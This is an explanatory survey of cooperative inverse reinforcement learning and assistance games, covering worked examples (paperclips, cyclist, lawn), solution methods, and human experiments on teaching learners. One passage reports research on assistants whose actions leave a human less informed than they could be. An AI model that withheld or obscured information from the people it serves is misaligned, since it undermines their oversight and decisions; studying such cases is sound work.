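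Fern and colleagues had already studied assistants that help a person reach a hidden goal, but they modelled the person as part of the environment. CIRL models the person as a player whose behaviour can change with the learner's rule, which makes teaching possible.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. A woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. First, while a robot watches, she makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then the robot works alone and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The robot's prior over θ is uniform.

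A literal demonstrator makes whichever option is worth most to her. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is always worth 1. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is as good as the alternatives only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The robot's best response is the option with the highest expected value under its posterior. If it sees two staples, its posterior for θ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each and 22.5 for 90 paperclips. By symmetry, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which has a value of 50, compared with 45 for either alternative.

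Now let the demonstrator respond to that rule. If θ is below 0.5, two staples earn her 2(1 − θ) now and 90(1 − θ) later, or 92(1 − θ) in total. One of each earns 1 + 50 = 51. The two are equal when

51 = 92(1 − θ), so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between those two values she does best to make one of each.

At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 to the demonstrator, while a paperclip and a staple together are worth 1, so she loses 0.02 by demonstrating one of each. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so she gains 4.1 in deployment.

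The robot has no reason to change its rule in response. A demonstration of two staples now implies that θ is between 0 and 0.446, so the robot should still make staples. A demonstration of one of each still gives an average θ of 0.5. The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium, and the best one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this equilibrium to prove their result about literal behaviour.

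The expected total is 69.27, compared with 69.00 if she stays literal. The improvement is small because only about 11% of the possible values of θ fall in the middle band, and a literal demonstration already gives the robot enough information about most of the others. If the robot knew θ from the start and she made whatever she liked best, the total would still be only 69.28, so three possible demonstrations are enough to give the robot almost all the information it can use.

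The width of the band depends on the demonstration weight α. In general the lower threshold solves

2α(1 − θ) + 90(1 − α)(1 − θ) = α + 50(1 − α)

and the example as stated has α = 0.5. As α falls towards 0, the band widens to run from 4/9 to 5/9. At α = 0.99 it still runs from 0.483 to 0.517. It shrinks to a single point only at α = 1, so in this game the literal likelihood is wrong for some values of θ whenever the demonstrator cares about deployment at all.

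### A coordinator who sees only what both players see

Alternating best responses found the equilibrium, but the procedure does not show whether a better pair of strategies exists. The direct way to find the best pair is to search over all of them. In general, this is a decentralised control problem, in which several decision-makers with different information pursue one goal. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

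Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, turn such problems into problems for one decision-maker. In their first example, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each must output a bit. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. The problem can instead be given to a coordinator who sees only the shared bit and hands each controller a prescription, a rule that says what to output for each value of the private bit. There are 16 pairs of prescriptions for each of the two values of the shared bit, so the coordinator has only 32 cases to compare.

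The answer is the same because the controllers don't need the coordinator. Each of them sees the shared bit and can work out the instructions alone, as long as they agreed on the coordinator's strategy beforehand.

In a CIRL game, the coordinator sees the states and past actions but not θ. At each step it chooses an action for the learner and gives the demonstrator a prescription δ that assigns an action to every possible θ. The demonstrator knows θ and takes the action δ assigns to it. The coordinator then rules out every θ for which δ prescribes a different action and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

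This makes the coordinator's task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker can't see the whole state. The hidden state has to contain everything relevant that the coordinator doesn't know. In a general team problem, that includes whatever each controller has privately observed and remembered, which can grow as the game goes on. In CIRL, the learner has no private information and the demonstrator's only private information is θ, which never changes, so the hidden state is the pair (s, θ). A game with 100 world states and four possible values of θ therefore has |S|·|Θ| = 400 hidden states, however long it lasts.

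The reduction also shows that the players don't need to remember the full history. An optimal policy for a POMDP depends only on the current belief about the hidden state. The coordinator sees s, so its belief concerns only θ, and the learner has seen exactly what the coordinator has seen. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the learner's action depends only on the current state and its posterior over θ, and the demonstrator's action depends only on those two things and θ. In this sense the learner's belief is a sufficient statistic, but the learner has to compute it with the right prescription. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the change in belief depends on the entire human policy as well as on the action the human took.

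The cyclist's game with a helpful learner is a minimal example of the method. It has two types and two roads, so there are four prescriptions, and for each one the learner picks tomorrow's road optimally.

| Hurried cyclist takes | Quiet cyclist takes | Average reward today | Average reward tomorrow | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main road | Lane | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Lane | Main road | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
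| Main road | Main road | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Lane | Lane | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The coordinator picks the first row. The second row is the worse of the cyclist's two equilibria. Neither player can do better there by changing strategy alone, but a coordinator who chooses for both never picks it.

### When the same game allows several codes

The paperclips game has a reversed code that is much sturdier than the cyclist's bad equilibrium, which might look like a fluke because the cyclist loses nothing by switching roads. In this code, two staples signal a taste for paperclips and two paperclips signal a taste for staples. A demonstrator who prefers staples therefore makes two paperclips, and the robot responds with 90 staples. Her payoff is 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ, which exceeds the 51 she would get by making one of each as long as θ is below 39/88 ≈ 0.443. The robot's responses are also optimal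 given what the demonstrations mean.

Under the reversed code, a demonstrator with θ = 0.2 makes two paperclips, worth 0.4 to her, and then receives 90 staples, worth 72. If she made two staples instead while the robot kept following the code, she would gain 1.2 in the demonstration. But the robot would then make 90 paperclips, worth 18, so she would lose 54 afterward.

The expected total under the reversed code is 68.28, about 1 less than under the best code. The reversed code is the worst of six possible codes, one for each one-to-one pairing of the three demonstrations with the three responses. All six give equilibria in this game because much more is at stake in deployment than in the demonstration.

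In this game, the expected total falls only slightly when the demonstrator and robot share a poor code, but it falls sharply when they use different codes. If the demonstrator follows the best code and the robot the reversed one, the expected total is about 24.8. A robot that ignored a literal demonstration and made 50 of each would achieve a total of 51.5, more than twice as much.

Nayyar and colleagues describe the general problem. If the decision-makers take turns adopting their best response until nobody can improve alone, the resulting strategies may not be the best ones for the team. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two ways of communicating have the same payoff. A person can press a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. Pressing blue to ask for red works as well as pressing red, provided the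 robot interprets it that way.

Two players can arrive at the better code if one designer controls both of them, because the designer can compute the optimal pair of strategies and install it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is clearly infeasible with people, although the solution might help to train people as better teachers. Fisac and colleagues point to what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are solutions people converge on because they stand out. Blue for blue is one, and so presumably is making staples to ask for staples. Focal points help less when no code looks natural or when the players come from different backgrounds.

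The players can also start from literal behaviour and take turns responding, as in the derivation above. Because the payoffs are shared, a best response cannot lower the expected total, so the players end with at least the 69.00 they started from, which rules out the reversed code. In the paperclips game, the process reaches the best code after one response from each player, though in larger games it may stop short of the optimum.

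The learner can also announce its rule. If it shares the demonstrator's payoff and announces its half of the optimal pair, the announcement is credible because the learner has no reason to break it later. The city with the toll booth had trouble making its announcement credible because it wanted to break its word after an honest ride. Someone designing a cooperative system should therefore consider telling users how the system will interpret what they do.

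### Solving the game faster

The coordinator's problem has few hidden states but many possible actions, because each action includes a complete prescription. With |A_H| demonstrator actions and |Θ| reward parameters, there are |A_H|^|Θ| prescriptions, each of which can be paired with any of the learner's |A_R| actions. Four actions for each player and four reward parameters give 4⁴ × 4 = 1,024 combinations at every step.

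Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this to |A_R|, or 4 in that case. Their method uses the fact that the demonstrator knows the whole hidden state. Planning works backwards from the last step and evaluates plans for the learner. A plan σ specifies an action a_R now and, for each action the demonstrator might take, a plan σ′ to follow next. By the time the algorithm evaluates σ, it already knows the value V(s′; σ′) of every later plan in every hidden state. Here s includes θ. The demonstrator's value for each action is then

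Q(s, a_H; σ) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V(s′; σ′)

and the value of the plan is

V(s; σ) = R(s) + γ max over a_H of Q(s, a_H; σ)

The maximum replaces the search over prescriptions. For each θ, the algorithm computes the demonstrator's response to the plan and discards the other actions. Discarding them doesn't make the policy worse, because the best action for a demonstrator with that θ is also best for the team. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal and that the method reduces the time and memory needed for each planning step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

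The same idea works by hand in small games. In the paperclips game, a rule for the robot assigns one of three responses to each of three demonstrations, so there are 3³ = 27 possible rules. For each rule, we can find the demonstrator's best reply at every θ and compute the expected total. The highest total is 69.27, so no pair of strategies does better.

Malik and colleagues tested the update in a cooking game. A human and a robot each add one ingredient per step, or wait, and both get a reward of 1 if they complete the recipe that the human has in mind. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds, which is about 3,500 times faster. The standard method ran out of memory (16 GB) at four recipes, while theirs solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Both methods scaled worse with the number of ingredients than with the number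 of recipes. For larger games they built the update into approximate POMDP solvers, and one of the games they solved had about 10¹⁰ states, though still only a few recipes.

In the solutions, the human teaches the robot even though nobody programmed her to. In one version of the game, a sandwich needs bread and meat, and soup needs bread, meat and tomatoes. A literal human who wants soup picks any of its ingredients, and if she picks bread, the robot still doesn't know which recipe she wants. In the optimal solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot knows she would have picked tomatoes for soup, so it infers that she wants a sandwich. With three ingredients, a human and robot playing optimally always completed the right recipe, while a literal human and a robot running IRL failed up to half the time.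 A pilot with 12 people provided some encouraging evidence that real people also teach this way.

### When the demonstrator teaches but makes mistakes

The coordinator's solution assumes that the demonstrator follows her prescription exactly. Fisac and colleagues replace her with someone who tries to teach but chooses noisily. Write b for the learner's current belief. The probability of each action has the Boltzmann form, but its Q-values now take the learner's reaction into account:

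P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The learner uses this as its likelihood:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) b(θ)

The two formulas depend on each other, as strategies and beliefs do in a signalling game. A solution is a fixed point, meaning a choice rule and a belief update that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues work backwards in time and find a fixed point at each step. They call the demonstrator pedagogic, and they call the learner pragmatic because it interprets each action as chosen partly for its effect on the learner.

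In the cyclist's game, suppose the learner copies today's road tomorrow and β = 1. For the hurried cyclist, the main road is then worth 4 over the two days and the lane 2, so this cyclist takes the main road with probability 0.881. For the quiet cyclist, the main road is worth 0 and the lane 4, so the probability is 0.018. One ride on the main road therefore raises the probability of "hurry" from 0.5 to 0.980, compared with 0.860 under a literal likelihood. A ride on the lane lowers it to 0.108, compared with 0.234. Copying is the learner's best response to these beliefs, so the learner behaves as the likelihood assumes.

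Noise also eliminates the cyclist's bad equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each type earns the same total from either road, so a noisy cyclist takes each road half the time. The learner then learns nothing from the ride and does better by picking the lane every day. The reversed code for paperclips would remain an equilibrium under modest noise, because a player who deviates from it alone usually loses a lot. Fisac and colleagues do not claim that their fixed point is unique, and they leave the choice between fixed points to later work.

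Their test used a kitchen game with four recipes and simulated humans. The table gives the share of games in which the pair cooked the intended recipe.

| Approach | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | No noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal human, robot running IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps when the human is very erratic, but at β = 5 it more than doubles the success rate. These figures come from humans who behave exactly as the robot assumes, so they show how much teaching helps when both sides have the right model.

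In one of the kitchen scenarios, the human acts the same way under both approaches, and only the robot's interpretation differs. The human wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot learns too little from this to change its belief, but a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it concludes that she wants soup and helps her make it.

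Malik and colleagues extend their update to noisy humans by replacing the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities can come from any choice rule that depends on her Q-values, such as the Boltzmann rule. In simulations with four recipes, they paired different kinds of human with robots trained on different assumptions. Averaged over the robots, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even with some noise in her choices. When she was literal, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time without noise and 40% with it.

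### Teaching a learner that doesn't expect it

Many real learners run ordinary IRL and will continue to. A demonstrator who knows this only needs to find her best response to a fixed algorithm, not an equilibrium. Finding that response still means solving a POMDP, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an approximate rule for rewards that are linear in features. The rule relies on the fact that an ordinary IRL learner tries to match the feature totals it observes.

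The demonstrator first computes φ_θ, the feature totals that the learner would expect to see from someone whose true parameter is θ. She then picks the trajectory τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward she earns during the demonstration. The second is a penalty, weighted by η, for showing feature totals that differ from φ_θ. When η = 0, the rule gives a literal demonstration. She wants to keep the learner's regret small, but evaluating that regret for every candidate trajectory takes a lot of computation, so the penalty stands in for it.

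The experiment used navigation on a grid. In the first half of the game, the demonstrator steered a robot from the middle of the map. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and moved on its own. Each location had either 3 or 10 features, which measured how close it was to certain fixed points. The learner used maximum-entropy IRL. For each number of features, the experiment compared literal and instructive demonstrations on 500 randomly drawn reward parameters.

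In an example with two areas of high reward, the literal demonstrator went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the maximum was. The instructive demonstrator visited both, which matters because the robot may start its own run close to the second-best area.

They measured the robot's regret, the distance between its inferred reward vector and the true one, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the trajectories that the two rewards predict. They analysed each measure separately because the three were not strongly correlated. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three, by margins far too large to be chance. For reward distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence, the advantage was greater with 3 features than with 10. They take this as a sign that fewer features are easier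 to teach.

A follow-up experiment varied β, which sets how reliable the learner expects the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A learner that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any demonstration. Many rewards share the same best trajectory, so if the learner expects perfect behaviour, the demonstrator cannot show which of them is correct. If the learner expects some noise, it expects a slightly different mix of trajectories for each reward, and the demonstrator can aim for the right mix. A designer who expects users to teach therefore has a reason to assume moderate noise, even if those users rarely make mistakes.

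All the demonstrations in these experiments came from an algorithm that knew the learner's method and the features, both of which a person would have to guess.

### Larger games

Until recently, researchers had solved only CIRL games with fewer than 20 possible reward parameters. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) study a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible parameters. They call it an assistance game, now a common name for games of this kind. A person builds a house in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The reward parameter θ is the complete plan, which specifies a block for every position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each correct change to the building adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong change subtracts 1.

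PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error, failed because the assistant's early attempts to place blocks were mostly wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action from the history so far. A tree search then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before the assistant acts.

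When working with a simulated human on houses it had never seen, the assistant built 27% of the structure itself and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO built 7%. AssistanceZero did equally well with search turned off after training, so extra computation during use doesn't explain the gap.

The choice of simulated human greatly affected how well the assistant performed. Models that build nearly optimally predicted real people's actions badly, while models that imitate recordings predicted them well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a simulated human that combined imitation and planning, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting assistant with real participants, it earned an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper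 and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants also needed fewer building actions than when they worked alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if someone removed one wrong block, it would remove the others of the same kind.

This is a best response to a fixed model of the human, not a solution to the whole game. Like the earlier work of Fern and colleagues, it treats the person as part of the environment. The modelled human teaches only as much as the recorded people did, and would not change if the assistant became better at picking up hints. Laidlaw and colleagues formally define the human's policy as depending only on the state and θ, and say earlier results show that nothing is lost by this. The corollary in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is weaker, since it lets the optimal policy depend on the learner's belief as well. A good teacher often needs to take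 that belief into account, for instance to stop teaching once the learner has understood.

Newer work on conversation also fixes a model of the person. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a dialogue as a cooperative game in which θ is what the user wants. The shared reward is the value of the final result minus a penalty for the actions along the way, so a clarifying question is worth asking only if it improves the result by more than its penalty. Given a model of the user, the game again becomes a POMDP for the assistant alone, and how well the assistant helps depends on how realistic that model is.

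Other work relaxes two assumptions in the definition of the CIRL game: that θ is fixed and that Θ is known in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that neither holds for assistants built on language models, whose users have open-ended goals that change as they talk. It proposes open-universe assistance games to represent such goals.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees the whole state. The assistant may then know things the human doesn't, and its actions can affect how much she finds out. The paper defines an action as interfering if some other action would have given her a more informative observation, and it studies when an assistant would interfere. The coordinator's method still applies to these games, but the hidden state has to include what each player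 has privately seen as well as the pair (s, θ).

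## Testing whether people teach, and what a wrong assumption costs

In every solution to the cooperative game, the demonstrator teaches and the learner treats each action partly as a lesson. If people are only doing the task, this learner reads too much into their actions. But a learner that assumes they are only doing the task will miss some of what they convey when they do teach. It is therefore worth testing whether people change their behaviour for a learner and, where no test is possible, working out which mistake does more harm.

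### People who show and people who do

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked one group of people to do a task and another group to show someone else how to do it. In their first experiment, 60 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. The doing group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The showing group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching them, and the partner didn't know which goal was right.

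Reaching a goal already reveals it, so the showing group had no obvious need to act differently from the doing group. They still tended to take routes that ruled out the other goals early. For two of the goals, one route was clearer than the other, and the showing group took it in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. For the third goal, the researchers' model of teaching predicted no difference, but the showing group swerved more often than the doing group.

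In the second experiment, 60 participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles. The researchers excluded two of them because of missing data. The goal was worth 10 points and white tiles were always harmless. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be harmless or subtract 2 points, which makes 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Both groups knew which colours were safe and earned money for their own points. The showing group also read that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus.

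The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth across the border between two safe colours.

| Average per participant | Doing | Showing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits that were to coloured tiles, after the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
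| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The two groups won about the same number of points, because neither harmless tiles nor extra steps lost them points. The experiment therefore shows that people teach when it takes only a little effort, but not how much they would give up to do so.

Ho and colleagues model the teacher as someone who imagines an observer running ordinary Bayesian IRL. Write P(θ | d) for the probability that this observer would give the true reward parameter after seeing demonstration d. The teacher picks d with probability

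P(d | θ) ∝ P(θ | d)^m

The exponent m sets how strongly the teacher favors informative demonstrations. At m = 0 the choice is random, and as m grows the teacher settles on the most informative one. In the cyclist's example, a literal learner gave "hurry" a probability of 0.860 after seeing the main road and 0.234 after seeing the lane. A hurried cyclist who teaches with m = 2 therefore takes the main road with probability 0.860² / (0.860² + 0.234²) = 0.931, while a literal one takes it with probability 0.731. This teacher considers only what the observer will infer and ignores the cost of the demonstration, like a demonstrator with α = 0.

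The teaching model fitted the showing group better than ordinary planning did, even when the planning model was allowed more noise, so the detours were not just random errors. The researchers also gave both groups' demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which came closer to the true tile values when it learned from the showing group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found the same benefit with computed demonstrations, but these demonstrations came from people who didn't know how the algorithm worked.

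### People who give up money to train a machine

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, analysed the answers of 213 people who each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Half the proposals came from another person and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training.

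The training group refused offers of $3 or less more often than the other group did, but the two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike. Whether the proposal came from a person or a machine made no significant difference.

Refusing an offer cost participants very little. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 lowered their expected bonus by 3 × 0.05 / 24 dollars, or about 0.6 cents. Participants may have been bargaining rather than teaching, because the rate rose to 15% in the later session and someone who planned to come back could refuse a poor offer now in the hope of better ones then. The buyer in Amin and colleagues' auctions does much the same when he turns down prices he would be willing to pay.

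To test this explanation, a second experiment added a group who would never encounter the AI themselves, although other people would. This group also accepted fewer unfair offers, so hope of personal gain cannot be the whole explanation.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers later invited participants to play again, telling them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before kept refusing as if they were still training one. A strategic demonstrator should return to literal behaviour once no one is learning from it, so at least some of their behaviour by then was habit.

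In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) followed up with three experiments on how much people deliberate when they train an AI. People might work out what benefits them, or they might follow a social norm without much thought. This matters for solving these games because the solutions assume that demonstrators weigh what is at stake, whereas a person who follows a norm may act the same way whatever the stakes.

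### Listeners who steer their recommendations

Recommendation systems infer tastes from clicks and listening times, and their users often know it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to measure how people respond to this. They recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657. Some participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest read nothing about how it worked. The player picked songs at random throughout, so song selection could not explain differences between the groups.

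Participants who read about likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read about listening time. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs in the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls than those who didn't. They also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues take this to mean that they gave up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they behave this way on real platforms. Some said they ignore content they like because they don't want to be flooded with more of it.

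Cen and colleagues found that participants who expected recommendations also clicked more on controls that no one had mentioned, even when they had read nothing about the algorithm. They use this finding to answer the objection that participants simply did what the researchers seemed to want. It is a good argument that the expectation of recommendations changed behaviour.

The evidence on the announced rule is weaker. If people used the like button to get better recommendations, reading that likes count should have affected them more when they expected recommendations, but the study found no significant interaction of this kind. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants brought habits from platforms such as Spotify, where they assume that likes count most. Some participants may also have used the button simply because the instructions drew attention to it. However, people who read about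 listening time gave fewer likes than those who read nothing, even though their instructions didn't mention likes.

### A test for strategic demonstration

The experiments so far suggest a general test, which varies whether the demonstrator is observed, how much deployment matters to them, and which inference rule they believe the learner uses. Suppose a hurried cyclist chooses noisily between the two roads, and a learner will then choose the road for n later days. Let Δr be how much better the main road is today, and Δv how much the cyclist expects to gain on each later day by having shown the main road. With the Boltzmann rule,

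ln [P(main road) / P(lane)] = β(Δr + nΔv)

A literal cyclist ignores the second term. A strategic cyclist takes it into account when a learner is present. n sets the term's size, and the announced rule determines Δv, which is 1 if the learner copies today's road and −1 if it does the opposite. The table gives the probability that the cyclist takes the main road when β = 1.

| Condition | Literal | Strategic |
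| --- | --- | --- |
| No learner | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Learner copies for one day | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Learner copies for three days | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| Learner does the opposite for one day | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| Learner does the opposite for three days | 0.731 | 0.119 |

The clearest sign of strategic behaviour is that the announced rule affects people's behaviour more as n grows and not at all when n is zero. An experiment therefore has to vary both the rule and the stakes, as Cen and colleagues did, and needs enough participants to detect the interaction.

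If behaviour changes when someone is watching, but neither the stakes nor the learner's rule makes a difference, the demonstrator may just be self-conscious or following a norm. If behaviour responds to the stakes but not the rule, the demonstrator probably cares about the outcome but has a fixed idea of how learners work, so it's better to ask what they believe than to compute a best response to the real rule. If behaviour responds to the rule but not the stakes, the demonstrator may be following instructions.

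If nothing changes, the demonstrator may be literal, or the test may have been a poor one. In the paperclips game with α = 0.5, literal and strategic demonstrators make the same things for about 89% of the possible values of θ. The tester should choose tasks where the predictions for literal and strategic demonstrators differ.

A change in behaviour doesn't by itself show whether the demonstrator is teaching or misleading. If a cyclist takes the lane whenever the learner is watching, it could be a quiet cyclist teaching their preference or a hurried one hiding theirs. The tester has to know θ to tell which. Ho and colleagues knew it because they had assigned the reward. When θ is unknown, the tester has to use behaviour in the condition with no learner as a baseline. The habit that Treiman and colleagues found makes it risky to measure this baseline after people have trained something, so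 the tester should measure it first or use different people.

However carefully the tester measures choices, they can't separate how much the cyclist cares about the later days from how much influence the cyclist thinks the demonstration has, because Δv combines the two. Suppose one cyclist is certain that the learner will copy. Another cares twice as much about the later days, but thinks the learner will copy with probability 0.75 and otherwise do the opposite. Both have the same Δv, because (0.75 − 0.25) × 2 = 1, so they behave identically in this condition. Asking cyclists separately about their beliefs can help if they answer honestly.

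The test also depends on demonstrators believing what the tester tells them. Someone who suspects hidden recording will treat the baseline as another demonstration. If they also ignore what the tester says about rules and stakes, they will act the same way in every condition and look like a literal demonstrator.

### Which mistake is safer

Often no one has run such a test, or some people teach and others don't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what a learner should assume in that situation when it shares the demonstrator's payoff. They define four strategies, each in terms of the one before:

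- H₀, the literal demonstrator, who just does the task
- R₀, the literal learner, which plays its best response to H₀
- H₁, the pedagogic demonstrator, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does
- R₁, which plays its best response to H₁. Milli and Dragan call it the pedagogic robot, and it corresponds to the pragmatic learner of Fisac and colleagues.

In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. A literal person is equally likely to use either if grass is allowed, and stays on the pavement if it is forbidden. A pedagogic person always walks on the grass when it is allowed, to show that it is.

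Suppose each case has a prior probability of 0.5, and the robot will later have to get past a lawn. It can cross the lawn, cut one corner, or stay on the pavement, which is worth 0. If grass is allowed, crossing is worth 10 and cutting the corner is worth 4. If grass is forbidden, crossing is worth -20 and cutting the corner is worth -1.

Both learners cross the grass after seeing someone walk on it, and they differ only in how they interpret a walk on the pavement. The literal learner assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed, so it cuts the corner, which is worth 4/3 − 2/3 = 0.67 on average. The pragmatic learner stays on the pavement because it concludes that grass is forbidden, since a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

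| Demonstrator | Learner | Payoff if grass is allowed | Payoff if forbidden | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order, with ties possible, in every game where both players receive the same payoff. Write U(H, R) for that payoff. The proof takes three lines:

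- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

The proof requires only that people's attempts to teach don't make a literal learner do worse, so people needn't be good teachers. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is more robust, because a literal learner with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pragmatic learner with a literal person.

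This is best understood as a worst-case result. In the table, the literal learner earns at least 3 and the pragmatic one at least 2.5. But the two mismatched pairings involve different people, and a designer can choose the learner but not the people. For either kind of person, the wrong learner earns 0.5 less than the right one. The rest of the gap between 4.5 and 2.5 is because pedagogic people are easier for either learner to learn from.

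If the designer knows roughly what share of people teach, the ranking doesn't determine which learner to use. With these payoffs, the pragmatic learner earns more on average if over half of people teach. If the penalty for cutting a forbidden corner were 1.5 instead of 1, that threshold would fall to a quarter.

Because so much depends on the demonstrator, Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to help people teach than to build learners on the assumption that people are already teaching. Simpler learners may work better in practice if people find them easier to teach.

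### Higher levels of reasoning

The recursion can continue, with H₂ responding to R₁, R₂ responding to H₂, and so on. The same proof ranks the four pairings of any two neighbouring levels, so overestimating the demonstrator by one level is never better than underestimating them by one.

To see the effect of the higher levels, suppose the teacher at each level is less exact. They choose grass or pavement with a probability proportional to how strongly that choice would make the learner one level down believe the truth. This is Ho and colleagues' teacher with m = 1. After a walk on the pavement, the literal learner puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3, and the learners at the next three levels put it at 1/5, 1/7 and 1/9. If the walker was literal, 1/3 is correct, and the error grows with each level.

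The ranking doesn't cover levels that are further apart. A demonstrator two levels above the learner may give hints that only a pragmatic learner would notice, such as the human waiting a turn in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen game.

### Both learners on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then ran both learners on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. They took their models of people from a follow-up that Ho and colleagues published in 2018. In these, the pedagogic person cares about the points on the grid as well as about teaching. On each step the person receives the ordinary reward plus

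κ × (b′(θ) − b(θ))

Here b(θ) and b′(θ) are the probabilities that a literal learner assigns to the true reward before and after the step, and κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Each learner started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, guessed the most probable one at the end, and was scored on how often it guessed correctly.

As the proof predicts, the literal learner was significantly more accurate with people who were trying to teach than the pragmatic learner was with people who were just doing the task. But contrary to the predicted ranking, the pragmatic learner was slightly less accurate than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. On this evidence, the literal learner is at least as good a choice whether or not people are trying to teach.

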